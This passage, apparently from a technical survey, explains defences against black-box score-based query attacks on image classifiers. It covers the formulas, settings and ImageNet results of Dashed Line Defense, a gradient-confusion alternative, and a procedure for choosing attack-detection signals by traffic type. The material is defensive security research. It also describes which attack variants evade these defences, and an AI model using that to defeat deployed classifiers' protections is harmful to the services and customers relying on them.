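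Fu and colleagues' own method, Dashed Line Defense (DLD), gives the attacker no consistent direction to follow. It changes the margin L, the gap between the two highest raw scores, which most score-based attacks try to reduce to zero. DLD divides the possible margins into intervals of width τ. For a margin in an interval that starts at b, it returns one of two values:

high = b + hτ + (1 − h)(L − b)

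low = b + hτ − h(L − b)

Narrow strips within each interval alternate between the two formulas. The high value falls as the true margin falls, while the low value rises. With the published settings, τ = 6 and h = 0.3, an attacker might see the following:

| True margin | Returned margin | Attacker's decision |
|---|---|---|
| 9.0 | 9.90 | starting point |
| 8.8 | 6.96 | accepts a better image |
| 8.3 | 7.11 | rejects a better image |
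| 8.0 | 9.20 | rejects a better image |
| 11.5 | 6.15 | accepts a worse image |

DLD never changes the predicted label, but it can change the confidence. With two classes, a true margin of 2.8 means a confidence of 94%, but DLD would return a margin of 0.96, which means a confidence of 72%. This matters to customers who use the confidence scores, for instance to decide which cases a person should check.

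Fu and colleagues tested DLD on 1,000 ImageNet images that each classifier had labelled correctly, against four versions of the Square attack with an L∞ limit of 0.05 and 2,500 queries. The table gives each defence's accuracy under the version that lowered it most.

| Classifier | No defence | Adversarial Attack on Attackers, improved version | DLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-50 | 1.6% | 36.8% | 60.9% |
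| RegNet-Y | 3.1% | 41.5% | 66.3% |
| MaxViT-T | 15.1% | 56.3% | 81.4% |

Even with DLD, Square succeeded on 39% of images against the weakest classifier. The version of the attack that worked best against DLD sometimes accepted worse images to escape false dead ends. That version is inefficient even without a defense, leaving the undefended WideResNet-50 with 58.1% accuracy, so a better adaptive attack may well exist. DLD's designers ran all these tests themselves, and only on images.

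*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) proposes an alternative that chooses the returned probabilities so that the attacker's estimated direction points away from the useful one. The method also keeps the top label and limits the total change in the probabilities. Unlike DLD, it needs access to the model's gradients.

Neither method affects label-only attacks. Changing the scores could still help a detector, because attackers who switch to label-only attacks usually need more queries, which gives the detector a longer sequence to analyze. The benefit would be smaller against an efficient label-only attack such as SurFree. Fu and colleagues describe detection from past queries as a largely separate problem and don't test combining it with changed scores.

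### Choosing signals for each type of data

The following procedure is an inference from these experiments. Nobody appears to have tested it as a whole.

1. Run the most efficient attack that produces valid examples, without a detector, and count its queries. Exclude any signal that needs more queries than most of these attacks send.
2. Replay legitimate traffic in its original order and measure how many extra false alarms the signal causes. Shuffled traffic would hide honest trends in the scores.
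3. Compare the signal with similarity alone at the same false-positive rate. Keep it only if it detects more attacks.
4. Attack the signal itself. For group totals, vary the distance measure and restart after each reset. For update directions, insert both unrelated and similar images. For score correlation, change the order of the queries.
5. If the service returns scores, find out whether customers need them. Returning only labels protects against score-based attacks more simply than altering the scores does.

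| Traffic | Signal to try first | Main risk | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied photographs | group totals, as in QPA | short attacks and L∞ attacks | tested on images, partly defeated |
| Camera stills | score correlation within similar groups | honest trends in the scores | designers' tests only |
| Long texts | group totals of edit similarity | drafts resubmitted many times, paraphrase | inference |
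| Chatbot prompts | group totals within a session | follow-up questions, several accounts | AdvGuard's tests, no adaptive test known |
| Malware | shared features combined with a falling malware score | attacks of fewer than ten queries | inference |

For malware, the defender should combine these signals with checks on each program alone, such as MalProtect's reconstruction error.
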